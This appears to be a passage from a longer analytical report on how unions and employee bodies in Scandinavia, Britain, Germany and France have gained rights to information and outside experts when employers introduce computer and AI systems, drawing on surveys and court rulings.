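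Participants have an interest in such a judgement, although user workshops and mock-ups have become ordinary tools of software design. They spread further than any other part of the Scandinavian work, and an employer could adopt them without giving a union any power. They serve a different purpose from an adversarial expert. The insurer's vendor could hold a workshop with claims handlers and improve the screens they use without ever letting them find out whether the tool marks part-timers down. The employer or vendor that runs the workshop also decides who attends and which suggestions to adopt.

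### Britain bargains over the effects

In 1979 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of British unions, urged its members to negotiate new technology agreements. By 1982 a survey could draw on 225 agreements involving new technology and 163 questionnaires from workplaces.

The number of agreements is a poor measure of how much influence they gave unions. The General and Municipal Workers' Union, for example, drew up a model agreement on three principles: job security, joint regulation by management and unions of the employment conditions that technology changed, and the removal of hazards to health and safety. These principles concern what happens to workers once a machine arrives, so a union could secure all three without anyone on its side examining how the machine worked. Other British proposals included advance notice and a part in design, but few unions managed to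 widen their bargaining that far.

According to *New Technology, the Economy and the Unions in Britain* (1982), most unions treated the agreements as productivity agreements, in which employees accept new ways of working in return for pay or other benefits. Official TUC policy, by contrast, implied that the agreements would extend industrial democracy, meaning workers' share in running the firm. Only a few white-collar unions negotiated more broadly, which the article attributes mainly to their unusual structure, bargaining power and membership. If this assessment is right, an expert would have made little difference to most of the other unions, because they were not bargaining over questions an expert could answer.

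*Technology accepted by British, says survey* (NZPA-Reuter, December 1985) reported on a Policy Studies Institute study of 1,200 British manufacturing workplaces. New technology had cost relatively few jobs and met little opposition from unions, and the researchers called its acceptance at work "a non-problem". This is some evidence against the fear that workers with a say will block every new machine, but poor evidence that the machines deserved to be accepted. As in Freeman and Lazear's model, workers who cannot tell a good system from a bad one may accept both.

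### Coverage and practice

By the end of the 1970s, technology agreements were widespread in Norway, at least on paper. *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*, a New Zealand newspaper report from November 1980, covers a seminar in Christchurch at which Nygaard described them. The agreements were said to cover 90% of Norwegian workplaces. Their main provisions were information about new systems, retraining and a right to take part in development. New Zealand had few agreements of any kind.

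Elgsaas and Hegna go further. They argue that Norwegian employers mostly introduced data systems in the 1970s and 1980s without conflict, largely because the unions had involved themselves in the subject and because the 1977 Act followed. This is a participant's interpretation, and the British survey casts some doubt on it. The survey also found little opposition, although Britain had no equivalent law and its agreements were usually much narrower.

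Nygaard was unusually frank about the weakness of such memories. Asked to write about the choices a scientist makes, Nygaard warned in *How many basic choices do we really make?* that the result could easily become a tale of good against evil with its author as the hero, and admitted not knowing how to avoid this.

The main critical assessment is *The Collective Resource Approach* (1994), by Kraft, an American sociologist, and Bansler, a Danish computer scientist. They examined the practical impact of all the work that followed from the Norwegian metalworkers' project, including the project itself. They concluded that workers and unions had not accepted the approach, and that it had not changed daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces in any major way. They argued that the reasons were partly ideological and partly built into Scandinavian industrial relations. They describe the approach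 as an attempt to give local unions power by exploiting the Scandinavian economies' need to keep improving their technology. They thought it even less likely to succeed in the United States, mainly because the union movement there was disintegrating.

The Danish computer scientist Morten Kyng disputed their judgement, and Bansler and Kraft (1994) replied in *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order*. On the central point, though, the two kinds of evidence are compatible. An agreement can cover nine workplaces in ten and still change little in most of them if few employees elect a data steward or few stewards ask for the documents. A lack of conflict could mean either that the stewards settled problems early or that they never found any.

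The agreements have lasted much better than the research projects. The 1990 version of the Norwegian framework kept the data steward, the access to documents and the outside expert. An annex on technological development and computer-based systems still appears in NHO and YS's *Hovedavtalen NHO YS 2022 2025* (2022), the basic agreement between N.A.F.'s successor and another union confederation. Unions therefore did not have to negotiate the same rights again for each new generation of machines. The agreements' survival does not show how often anybody used the right to an expert, and it might even mean that employers did not find the right much of a burden.

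### Why the agreements changed so little

Timing is a plausible part of the explanation. The 1978 framework let stewards present their views before the firm put its decisions into effect, which could be well after it had chosen a system. A commentary printed with the agreement went further, calling for information before any important decision. By 1990 the framework recommended that the two sides discuss how employees could help develop or choose a technology before the firm made its final choice. The negotiators had evidently noticed that stewards could be consulted too late. But late involvement cannot explain everything, because the 1977 Act had already given Norwegian employees a right to take part in design, and Kraft and Bansler still found little change.

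A subtler problem is that worker representatives may come to think like managers. The texts contain no count of how many did, but they show some sources of pressure. The LO and N.A.F. agreement required both shop stewards and employers to do their best for peaceful and effective cooperation. Works councils, made up of managers and employees, had to work for "sound and correct rationalization" and promote understanding of its importance. Their members had to keep financial and production information secret if management asked. A data steward in such a firm might learn about computers on a course the company paid for, then spend months in project groups with the company's specialists. It would be natural for the steward to start judging systems by the specialists' standards and to see colleagues' objections as ignorance.

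The Norwegian arrangements offered some protection against stewards who came to share management's views. Stewards normally served for one year at a time, so members could replace them. The 1978 commentary also recommended that the data steward be one of the ordinary stewards or join their committee, which would keep the technical specialist in touch with people with other grievances. But members had to notice the change in a steward's views first, and the person best able to explain a bad system to them was the same steward who had come to approve of it. An outside expert could have given them a second opinion, if management had agreed to one.

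Dependence on a few friendly researchers seems to better explain why the pilot projects differed from ordinary workplaces. Elgsaas and Hegna point out that Norway had few computer experts in the 1960s and 1970s, and fewer still who cared about politics and the social effects of their work, so the same people appear repeatedly. Nygaard led the metalworkers' project, advised the union at Viking-Askim and later sat on the Labour Party's data committee with Elgsaas. Jan Balstad, a union official on the project's steering committee, chaired that party committee. Later in the 1970s, two more unions, one for commercial and office employees and one for chemical workers, obtained three-year projects. A national agreement could give thousands of workplaces the same rights at once, but it could not provide each of them with a researcher like Nygaard. The textbook and the steward's training were attempts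 to help workers manage without such a researcher.

Weak bargaining power probably mattered at least as much. Under the Norwegian framework, the system went ahead unless the two sides agreed otherwise, so in practice the employees had the burden of proof. The Swedish act had the same effect when negotiations failed. Shin's analysis suggests that this is the worst arrangement for a side with little information, because any fault it cannot prove stays in the system. A German works council today is in a stronger position when its consent is required. The exceptional white-collar unions in Britain could negotiate about more than productivity partly because they had bargaining power.

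Recession explains the agreements' limited effect better in Britain than in Norway. According to *New Technology, the Economy and the Unions in Britain*, most unions went along with managers who were trying to get through the slump while investing as little as possible in new technology. A union that fears closures has good reason to put jobs and pay first, and it has few designs to discuss if the firm buys few machines. But the Norwegian and Swedish rights lasted through both good and bad economic years, so a slump cannot be the main reason they had little effect on daily work.

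The last explanation is that firms increasingly bought their software ready-made. At Viking-Askim the union negotiated with the company that would decide how the system worked. When a supplier designs a program for hundreds of customers, the employer can offer its staff a choice of products and some control over the settings, but usually little influence over the design. The 1990 framework partly reflects this, since it refers to "developing and/or choosing" technology. UTOPIA dealt with the problem by working directly with a supplier, but that is much harder to arrange for every workplace than a meeting with the local manager.

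Technology agreements also bind only the employers and unions that sign them, not suppliers. LO and N.A.F. had a joint Cooperation Council, whose costs they split equally, that could investigate relations at a firm and hire experts but could not ask for trade secrets. A data steward at the insurer could have demanded everything in the company's files on the scoring tool. Those files would probably include the contract, the manual and the settings, but not the training recordings or the accuracy tests, which would stay with the vendor.

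## How is Germany's right to an employer-paid AI expert used?

Section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act gives German works councils a right similar to the one in the Norwegian agreement of 1982, which let employees consult an outside expert at the firm's expense if management agreed. Since 2021, a German employer can no longer refuse an AI expert on the grounds that the council does not need one, but it can still object to the choice of expert or the fee.

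### What the two sides must still agree

Under the general rule, a council may bring in an expert if it needs one to do its job properly and has reached an agreement with the employer. It must first use the knowledge available inside the firm. The insurer could therefore offer its council an afternoon with the IT department and argue that this was enough.

The 2021 amendment removes that argument for AI. If a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI to carry out its duties, an expert automatically counts as necessary. A teaching case from Ruhr-Universität Bochum calls this an irrebuttable presumption, which no evidence from the employer can overturn. According to the explanatory memorandum to the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (2021), the employer and the council then only have to agree on the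 cost and the person. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) therefore overstates the right when it says that councils can consult an AI expert without management's permission.

In practice the agreement must also define the task, because the presumption covers only AI. It would apply to an expert who examined the insurer's scoring tool, but not to one who advised on the bonus scheme in general. If the council wanted a second expert on the same tool, it would have to show why it needed one. The two sides can also agree on a standing expert the council can call at short notice.

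If the employer refuses, the council can ask a labour court for a ruling that replaces the employer's agreement. If the council hires an expert before the court rules, the employer may not have to pay the bill. But going to court takes time, and the insurer wants an answer within weeks.

The council's right to withhold consent to monitoring technology may help it more. The Act requires consent for technical devices "intended" to monitor behaviour or performance. Since a 1984 ruling, the Federal Labour Court has applied this to any device capable of such monitoring. BVAU's *Stellungnahme* (2021), a submission to parliament from an association of company employment lawyers, criticises this reading as contrary to the Act's wording. Under the court's reading, the insurer's tool needs consent whatever the insurer intends to do with the scores, and whether or not the tool counts as AI. If the insurer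 rejects the council's expert, the council can decline to approve the tool. The council has no such power over an AI system that changes how people work but cannot monitor them, and the employer usually only has to inform and consult the council about it.

### How many councils have used the right?

The best figures come from two telephone surveys by the publicly funded Weizenbaum Institute. *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski 2024) covers 385 workplaces surveyed between December 2023 and April 2024. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack 2026) covers 440 workplaces surveyed in 2025, of which 160 were also in the first survey. Interviewers spoke to a manager at every workplace, and also to a works councillor, usually the chair, at 224 workplaces in the first survey and 233 in the second.

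Every workplace in the sample had a council and at least 50 employees. The researchers sampled randomly within quotas, so that about half the workplaces had 250 employees or more, and chose industries with a high potential for AI, including insurance. The results therefore describe workplaces like the insurer much better than they describe German workplaces in general, most of which have no council.

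In the first survey, 16% of councils had used the 2021 right, compared with 17% in the second. The second report does not give the base for these percentages. In the first report, Krzywdzinski counted 24 councils that had used the right, which is 11% of all 224 councils but 16% of the 149 whose workplaces used AI. The base is therefore almost certainly the smaller group, which also makes more sense because a council at a workplace without AI may have nothing for an expert to assess. If the second survey used the same base, about 29 of some 170 councils had used the right. Samples of this size could easily miss a rise or fall of several percentage points.

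These figures are also cumulative, so roughly five in six councils at workplaces with AI had never used the right about four years after the amendment. One reason may be that employers' refusals were not the main obstacle before the amendment. The government's bill cites a 2017 survey in which 60% of councils did not use experts on digital technology, but only 2% of those said the employer had prevented it. Some councils may not have asked because they expected a refusal, but others probably lacked the time, did not know whom to ask or saw no need.

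The government expected few councils to use the right. It estimated that 1,371 councils a year, out of 108,000 establishments with a council, would each hire an expert for one day at €833, at a total cost to business of about €1.1 million. In one day, an expert could read the vendor's documentation and explain it to the insurer's council, but could hardly test the tool on the insurer's data. The surveys do not report how long the experts worked, what they examined or whether they found any faults.

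### More information, but not enough advice

The surveys also covered councils' knowledge of AI and their dealings with management. The table's last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed.

| Share of works councils | 2024 survey | 2025 survey | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% | 0.02 |
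| Enough training on offer | 42% | 57% | 0.01 |
| Enough time to study the technology | 34% | 39% | 0.39 |
| Enough expertise of their own | 32% | 37% | 0.41 |
| Enough advice from outside experts | 47% | 33% | 0.01 |
| Dispute with management over what counts as AI | 22% | 28% | Not reported |
| Agreement specifically on AI | 2% | 13% | Below 0.01 |

The first five rows cover only councils at workplaces that use AI. The row on disputes probably does too, while the last row covers all the councils interviewed.

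Even after the improvement, just over a third of councils said they had enough information to understand the systems in use. Managers have much more help. In 2025, 61% of workplaces worked closely with software companies on AI, 37% with consultancies and 30% with research institutions. Only 17% of managers at workplaces with AI said finding suitable outside advice was a challenge. This difference in access to advice partly explains the gap between the two sides.

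Fewer councils thought they had enough outside advice, which is surprising because most of their other resources had improved. The same fall appears among the workplaces that took part in both surveys, so a change in the sample is unlikely to explain it. But over the same period, the share of councils that had used outside advice to learn about AI rose from 12% to 26%.

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that general advice no longer satisfies councils once their firms introduce particular systems, though they leave the question open. This seems plausible, because a councillor who has taken a course on AI can better see what a general briefing leaves out. The fall is therefore weak evidence that experts have become harder to find. Many councils also seem to get outside advice without using the 2021 right. If the 26% refers to all 233 councils, about 60 had taken such advice, twice as many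 as had used the right. Some may have gone to a union or relied on the general rule.

Agreements specifically on AI spread much faster than use of the right, from 4 workplaces to 31. Among the workplaces surveyed twice, they rose from 2 to 12, so this increase is also real. Since use of the right barely changed, most of the new agreements probably did not depend on it. Councils and managers can also draw on published guides such as *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), in which Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, sets out the main elements of a works agreement on AI. But an agreement can consist of general principles, and councils and managers can sign one without anybody having tested a system.

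### Do expert fees cause disputes over what counts as AI?

The expert counts as necessary if the insurer's tool is AI, but the council has to prove that it needs one if the tool is ordinary statistical software. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that the cost of experts may therefore be one reason for disputes over the definition of AI. The BVAU predicted such disputes in 2021, because the amendment did not define AI and vendors often use the label for standard software. Haipeter and colleagues describe employers who restricted the term to self-learning systems to limit works councils' say. French courts have also had to decide when employee representatives may appoint an expert on AI.

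The surveys provide little evidence that fees explain the increase, and there may not have been one. The first report gives the share of councils with such a dispute in the first survey as 19%, based on the 149 councils at workplaces with AI, but the second report gives it as 22%. If 22% is right, the rise to 28% could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

Use of the right has stayed nearly constant, but this does not show whether fees are causing more disputes either. An employer that wins the argument over the definition may avoid paying for an expert, so disputes could increase without more councils hiring experts.

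The disputes may have other causes. The share of workplaces with at least one AI system in regular use rose from 50% to 62%, which probably brought more borderline cases. The EU's AI Act requires firms to train employees who work with AI, so the definition of AI now matters for reasons unrelated to experts. Better-trained councillors may also be more willing to challenge management's description of a system. The BVAU itself estimates that an expert usually costs a few thousand euros, which is little for a firm with 600 employees, although it also mentions councils hiring experts for tens of thousands. The link between fees and disputes is only a reasonable guess until a study compares councils that asked for an expert with those that did not, and records the fees.

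### Why the surveys cannot show whether experts help

Krzywdzinski found two very different kinds of workplaces. In the first survey, 118 councils said management always or often involved them when it introduced new technology. They had far better resources than the 106 councils that said this happened only sometimes or never.

| Share of works councils in the first survey | Regularly involved | Not regularly involved |
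|---|---|---|
| Enough information from management | 41% | 11% |
| Enough time to study the technology | 50% | 21% |
| Enough advice from outside experts | 61% | 36% |
| Disagreement over when to seek outside expertise | 19% | 52% |

The division remained in 2025, when 53% of works councils were regularly involved in introducing new technology but only 35% in planning it. Both kinds of workplace exist in every industry surveyed, and cooperation is only slightly more common in large workplaces.

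This makes it hard to tell what difference an expert makes. Suppose experts have no effect on whether councils and management reach an agreement on AI. In 100 cooperative workplaces, 30 councils have an expert and 20% of all councils reach an agreement. In 100 workplaces with more conflict, 10 councils have an expert and 5% of all councils reach an agreement. Across all 200 workplaces, 16% of councils with an expert have an agreement, compared with 12% of those without. Experts appear to help, but only because councils that have them are more likely to be in cooperative workplaces.

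The error could instead make experts look useless even if they did some good. A council that gets on well with management may get its questions answered informally and never need section 80(3), while a council in a bitter dispute insists on its legal right to an expert. Experts would then be used mostly where agreements were hardest to reach. Krzywdzinski divides the 24 councils that used the right by industry, but not by how well they cooperate with management, so the direction of the error is unknown.

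### Strong participation at Deutsche Telekom

At Deutsche Telekom, the former state telephone company, a well-organised works council has achieved a lot with little visible help from outside experts. Nearly 80% of the company's employees belong to a union. The group works council, which represents staff across the company, has a specialist IT committee. In October 2022 the council and management signed an "AI Manifesto". Haipeter and colleagues studied it through company agreements and interviews with councillors.

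Management must tell the council early about a planned system, including its data sources and how the company will check the quality of the model. The council then helps draw up a profile of the system and places it on a five-level scale of potential harm. A system at the lowest level needs no new rules. The highest level covers systems that could monitor employees' performance or behaviour with consequences for their pay. Management cannot introduce these systems without the council's consent. A tool like the insurer's, whose scores affect bonuses, would belong at this level. The council can also demand an extra check if it suspects a system is breaking the agreement.

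A joint group of experts from management and the council receives the methods and results of the system's training and testing. The council may call in further experts under section 80(3), but Haipeter and colleagues describe no case in which it did. The council seems to have got its knowledge mainly from its own specialists, training at the company's expense and the joint group. The joint group gives the council test results that an outside expert might struggle to get, but it also serves management, so it is not the same as an expert paid to act for the council alone.

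Councillors told Haipeter and colleagues that they had rarely needed their veto, and then often only because of misunderstandings. Early information may have solved most problems, but the councillors helped design the process and have an interest in its success. The researchers mention no fault that the council found in a system, and they call for more research on how the agreement works in practice.

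Few councils could copy this model. Even at Siemens, where a team from the metalworkers' union IG Metall advised the council, there was no general agreement on AI by 2023, and the council dealt with systems only after the company had introduced them. Smaller councils got more direct help from a union project called Arbeit 2020 ("Work 2020"), in which outside consultants and union officials held up to ten workshops at each workplace. Nearly 100 companies took part, and about 20 agreements followed, mostly on the council's right to participate in digital projects. The project shows that advisers can work with councils on a fairly large scale. But there were no similar workplaces for comparison, so nobody can say how many agreements the councils would have reached without the project.

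### Objections and proposals for reform

The BVAU argued in 2021 that the amendment was unnecessary because most councils already had members with enough expertise and could call on knowledgeable colleagues. It also said that employers and councils rarely argued over whether an expert was necessary when the council's consent was required. The 2017 survey cited in the bill gives some support to the second point, since few councils said their employer had prevented them from using an expert. The Weizenbaum surveys count against the first point, since only about a third of councils at workplaces with AI thought their own expertise was sufficient. In-house specialists can fill some of the gap, but at the insurer they may be the same people who chose the tool.

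The BVAU expected experts to work for three or four days per case, as it said they had when firms introduced new software and telephone systems in the 1980s and 1990s. It expected them to charge at least €1,000 a day, which comes to €4.1 million to €5.5 million a year using the government's figure for the number of cases. That is up to five times the official estimate, but only €3,000 to €4,000 per case. The BVAU's stronger complaint is that the amendment sets no limit on an expert's time and no standard for who counts as an expert. Employers can negotiate over both, because the choice of expert and the cost still require their agreement, but that gives the two sides more to argue about.

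The BVAU also feared delay. It said that agreements on software already take immense effort, and that many of them only record that the employer will not use any performance data. The government had already argued that councils could react faster if nobody had to argue about whether an expert was necessary, which would help employers too. Neither side gave figures on how long such negotiations take.

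As an alternative, the BVAU suggested that a federal commission, perhaps with equal numbers of employer and employee representatives, could certify AI products, because many firms use the same ones. This could save hundreds of councils from commissioning the same examination. It would also help a council that cannot get the vendor's accuracy tests. But a certificate for the insurer's tool would not show whether the insurer's own settings and evening shifts put part-timers at a disadvantage.

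Employers and unions still want to change the law in opposite directions. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a textile employers' association, proposes changing the rule on experts and narrowing the right of consent over monitoring technology. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from the German trade union federation, calls for clear new rules on AI, including on co-determination. The Bundesrat (2025), the chamber that represents the federal states, called the 2021 reform a first step and said that the Works Constitution Act no longer adequately reflects the way people work. The right to decide provisionally in urgent cases, which employers demanded in September 2026, would also affect experts. If the insurer could start using its tool before the council agreed, the expert's report might arrive after the first bonuses had been paid.

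The government promised to evaluate the 2021 reform after five years, and a research institute is doing so with a university partner, according to IAW's *Evaluation of the Works Council Modernisation Act (BRModG)*. An opinion attached to the bill says the evaluation should examine whether the new rules have demonstrably supported councils, including through easier access to experts. The evaluators plan to rely mainly on surveys of councils and establishments, along with union statements. These sources could show whether councils find it easier to hire an expert, but to show whether the experts improve scrutiny, the evaluators would also need the experts' reports and a record of what employers changed afterwards.

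## When do French courts let staff committees appoint an AI expert?

Unlike a German works council, a French staff committee can appoint an expert by its own vote, and an employer that objects has to go to court. Employees elect the committee (comité social et économique, or CSE), and firms with at least 50 employees must consult it on new technology. French judges have often made employers consult the committee about AI, but they have been more reluctant to accept its appointment of an expert.

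### From the vote to the report

Article L.2312-8 of the Labour Code requires employers to consult the staff committee before introducing new technology or making an important change to health, safety or working conditions. The employer must supply precise written information, allow enough time to examine it and give reasons for its response. It cannot start the project until the consultation ends, according to *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a note by the law firm Flichy Grangé. But the committee's opinion does not bind the employer. If the committee gives no opinion by the deadline, the law treats this as a negative opinion, as the metalworkers' federation FTM-CGT (2021) explains, and the employer can go ahead.

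A committee may call in an accredited expert if the firm introduces new technology or plans an important project that changes health, safety or working conditions. OPPBTP's *Article L2315-94 du Code du travail* (2022), a commentary from the building industry's safety body, adds that the committee may do so when there is a serious existing risk. OPPBTP's *Article R2315-51 du Code du travail* (2022) explains that accreditation means a certificate of competence from a certifier approved by Cofrac, the national accreditation body. A data scientist without the certificate does not qualify, although the committee can hire one entirely at its own expense.

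Because both kinds of expert exist, the committee's vote has to name the legal basis for the appointment. FGTA-FO's *Veille juridique du 27 février au 12 mars 2026* (2026), a union bulletin, reports a case in which some members were willing to pay if management refused, while others insisted that the firm pay. The vote named no legal basis, and in February 2026 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for labour disputes, held that the employer could challenge it for that reason.

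A consultation normally lasts one month, or two if the committee appoints an expert. If the insurer were French and its committee appointed an expert at the first meeting, the timetable would look roughly like this:

| Days after the vote | What should have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 3 | The expert has asked the insurer for documents |
| 8 | The insurer has handed them over |
| 10 | The expert has told the insurer the expected cost, scope and length of the work |
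| 20 | The insurer has challenged the cost, scope or length, or lost the right to |
| 45 | The expert has delivered the report |
| 60 | The committee has given its opinion, or the law treats it as negative |

Souffrance et Travail's *Modalités et délais de contestation d'un expert désigné* (2022) gives the time limits for documents, and DREETS PACA, a regional labour office, gives those for the cost notice and the report. The expert has just over five weeks to work with the documents. If they are incomplete, the committee can ask a judge to order disclosure of the rest, but the deadline stays the same unless the judge extends it.

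Under *Article L2315-86* (French Business Law), the employer can challenge the need for an expert, the choice of expert, the expected cost, scope and length, and later the final cost, within ten days each time. A challenge to the need for an expert halts the expert's work and normally pauses the consultation period until the judge rules. If the judge annuls the committee's vote to appoint the expert, the expert has to repay the employer, although the committee may choose to cover the sum. An expert firm therefore takes a financial risk when it accepts work on a doubtful legal basis.

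The employer pays 80% of the expert's bill and the committee pays 20% when the ground for the appointment is new technology. The employer pays the whole bill when the ground is a serious existing risk.

### Crédit Mutuel and IBM Watson

An early dispute concerned the bank Crédit Mutuel, which adopted Watson, IBM's language-processing software. Rublé (2018), the head of the bank's computing subsidiary, describes the project from management's side in *La mise en place du cognitif au sein du Crédit Mutuel*. The bank's 20,000 advisers received more than 300,000 e-mails a day. Watson identified what each customer wanted, marked urgent messages and suggested replies. Other Watson tools answered advisers' questions about insurance and savings. The bank introduced the first tools in 2,800 branches in the first half of 2017.

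French firms then had a separate health and safety committee, and the employer paid for its expert in full. According to Spire (2017), the committee could appoint an expert only for a serious risk or for an important project that changed health, safety or working conditions. New technology alone was not enough. When a health and safety committee at Crédit Mutuel appointed an expert on Watson, a court annulled the appointment because it found that Watson would make advisers' work easier and have only minor effects on their working conditions. The Court of Cassation upheld that decision in April 2018.

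Rublé's own account suggests the effects were less minor. It describes new permanent jobs around the software and an organisational challenge that always comes with such systems. Two of the bank's specialists reading the same e-mail interpreted it differently in one case out of five, and the virtual assistants gave a satisfactory answer only about two-thirds of the time. Rublé also reports that over 80% of users were satisfied and that advisers found the right answer faster in 60% of cases. These are management's figures, and the committee could not have cited most of them when it voted because they describe the tools in use. An expert might have asked what happened to urgent messages that Watson ranked as routine.

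### Judges order consultation on AI

A reform in 2017 merged the health and safety committee and other staff bodies into today's staff committee. Under the new rules, new technology became a ground on which the committee could appoint an accredited expert, alongside an important project. The main rulings on AI are these:

| Ruling | System | Consultation | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Cassation, April 2018 | Watson at Crédit Mutuel | Not the point decided | Appointment annulled |
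| Nanterre, 14 February 2025 | AI applications in a pilot phase | Ordered, with suspension | No decision reported |
| Créteil, 15 July 2025 | Writing and transcription tools at a trade publisher | Ordered, with suspension | No decision reported |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 | France Télévisions' platform for generative AI | Ordered, with suspension | Not requested |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 | New version of France Télévisions' staff chatbot | Refused | Not requested |
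| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 | Skills software at CS Group | Ordered, with suspension | Left to a different procedure |
| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Four-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot | Found unnecessary | Appointment annulled |
| Paris Court of Appeal, 21 May 2026 | Newsroom tools at a specialist publisher | Ordered, with suspension | No decision reported |

In the February 2025 Nanterre case, the AI applications were still officially in a pilot phase. *Intelligence artificielle*, by the law firm CMS, whose commentaries generally take the employer's side, reports that some employees had already been using them for several months. The judge therefore treated the pilot as the start of the roll-out.

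The publisher in the Créteil case had repeatedly refused to negotiate with its committee over the use of AI. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, the ruling was the first to expressly treat an AI tool as new technology under the Labour Code. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended, but allowed the firm's working groups on AI to continue.

The Paris Court of Appeal later took an even broader view. According to Flichy Grangé, it held that a tool is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere and some employees already use AI on their own initiative. This was probably the same dispute as the Créteil case, because the tools and the type of publisher closely resemble each other and appeals from Créteil go to the Paris court. The two rulings therefore should not count as separate evidence that judges agree.

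In Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), the judge reached different conclusions on two tools at the public broadcaster France Télévisions. The first, a platform called MedIAGen, gave employees access to generative AI and let them build assistants for their own tasks. About 800 employees had used it since spring 2024, and management wanted to offer it to everyone. Management argued that use was voluntary and that the platform only made existing tools safer. The judge replied that new technology no longer has to be important, as the law required before 2018, and that it is enough that the technology may affect workers. Management had itself cited greater operational efficiency when presenting the platform.

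The second tool was a chatbot that answered employees' questions about topics such as leave. Its new version used a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, instead of an older method of processing language. The judge decided that this was not new technology, because the committee had given its opinion on the first version in 2022 and the update mainly added topics and documents. The committee had warned that wrong answers might lead staff to give up their rights. The judge said this risk already existed, since only about 85% of the old version's answers were right. But the old version's error rate doesn't show how often the language model is wrong, or how convincing its wrong answers are. An expert could have tested both versions on the same questions.

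The CS Group case is the closest to the insurer's. The technology firm had used a program called Whoz in two business units to record skills and generate CVs, and planned to replace it with Napta and Cornerstone Skills. In Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that Whoz had already used AI and that the new programs did not do substantially more. But all employees would now use them, and managers would use the data in yearly appraisals, which they had not done with Whoz. The committee won without evidence about how the algorithms worked, because the judge took these facts from management's presentation and the minutes of a committee meeting.

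The committee also asked the judge to make CS Group comply with its September 2025 vote to appoint an expert and answer the expert's requests. The judge ruled that this claim belonged in a different fast-track procedure, so did not decide whether the committee was entitled to an expert. The Paris judge had also refused to order France Télévisions to hand over a long list of documents, including some on the algorithms and the reliability of answers, because the consultation had not yet begun.

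### Why experts have a harder time

CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* describes the same pattern, in which judges are fairly favourable to committees on consultation but more cautious about experts. No judge in these cases upheld an expert's appointment against an employer's objection, but only the Watson and Copilot rulings decided that question. Both committees justified the expert by claiming an important change to working conditions, which is harder to prove than the introduction of new technology.

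CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* reports that in the Copilot case, employees could volunteer to use Microsoft's AI assistant for four months. The judge annulled the expert's appointment for two reasons, either of which would have been enough. First, the employer was still experimenting and had not decided on a full roll-out. Second, the committee's fears about lost jobs, devalued skills and more intense work were hypothetical, since the assistant was not aimed at particular tasks or posts. The judge did not consider higher productivity by itself a danger to health.

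The committee might have done better to cite new technology as its legal ground, given the judge's reading of the law in the France Télévisions case. CMS thinks the committee would still have lost, because it believes even new technology requires consultation only if effects on work or workers are foreseeable. The Court of Cassation will probably have to settle this. Meanwhile, committees have won on consultation by citing new technology, and the Labour Code lets them appoint an expert on the same ground. A committee that wins a consultation order therefore has a good argument for an expert, provided its vote to appoint one cites new technology.

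The cases that reach court are a biased sample. Employers have no reason to sue over an expert they accept, so the rulings do not show how often committees appoint AI experts without a legal challenge.

### Does a committee have to know the answer first?

A committee may have to show that an AI system will affect work before it can appoint an expert to study those effects. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026) made this problem worse, although the case did not involve AI. Konbini, a digital media company, planned to dismiss nine people, including eight journalists, a quarter of those in its newsroom. The committee voted to appoint an expert to study the effects on the remaining staff. All its evidence of overwork dated from after the vote, and management had not yet presented any plan for reorganising the newsroom. The court accepted that the project was only an outline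 on the date of the vote, and it upheld the annulment of the committee's decision.

This ruling gives employers a reason to reveal little at the first meeting. Konbini's management had described its plan only briefly, and the lack of detail counted against the committee. Revealing little is a version of the feigned ignorance in Xu and Suen's model, except that here an employer may gain even if it is honestly undecided.

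Employers can reasonably answer that, without some test of risk, a committee could commission an expensive report on every software update. Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor writing for CMS, argues that a committee must give objective grounds for a foreseeable risk but does not have to prove that harm has occurred. He says it cannot use an expert's report to justify afterwards a consultation that it demanded without those grounds. He adds that France Télévisions employees had used MedIAGen for months before the committee demanded a consultation, which was long enough to notice at least some effects.

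How hard this test is to meet depends on the tool. The insurer's committee could use management's slides, which would show that the scores affect bonuses. A similar fact about appraisals was enough for consultation at CS Group, so the committee would not need to show that the tool marks part-timers down by six points. The test is much harder to meet for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody knows in advance what employees will use it for. Observing a trial could supply the missing evidence, but in the Copilot case the trial was a reason to refuse the expert. If the expert has to wait until the trial ends, the employer may have signed the contract by then. The Nanterre ruling of February 2025 offers some protection, because it prevents an employer from calling a roll-out a trial indefinitely.

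A simple compromise would be to let a committee appoint an expert for a few days at the start of a pilot, solely to agree with the employer on what to measure. The full report could then depend on the pilot's results.

### What suspension is worth

Suspension gives the committee bargaining power that its non-binding opinion does not. CS Group put its new programs on hold before the judge had ruled, although its licence for Whoz was due to expire on 7 November 2025. The ruling came only at the end of January, and the consultation still had to follow. A firm in that position might well agree to an expert, or to limits on how managers use the data, in return for a quick opinion.

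The fines for disobeying the court orders are modest. CS Group faced €500 a day for at most 90 days, or €45,000, if it failed to open the consultation, and the same again if it failed to suspend the programs. France Télévisions faced €1,500 a day for up to six months, or about €270,000, for each of its two obligations. The delay may cost a large employer more than the fines.

Challenging an expert can also delay the employer's own project. The code requires judges to decide such challenges within ten days, but Konbini sued on 4 November 2024 and got its judgment on 18 March 2025, more than four months later. Konbini did not have to delay its dismissals, because the Cour de cassation held that the consultation period had kept running. The law gives committees no right to an expert when they are consulted on fewer than ten redundancies. They do have that right when consulted on new technology,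 so an insurer that challenged its committee's expert for as long would have to keep its scoring tool switched off in the meantime.

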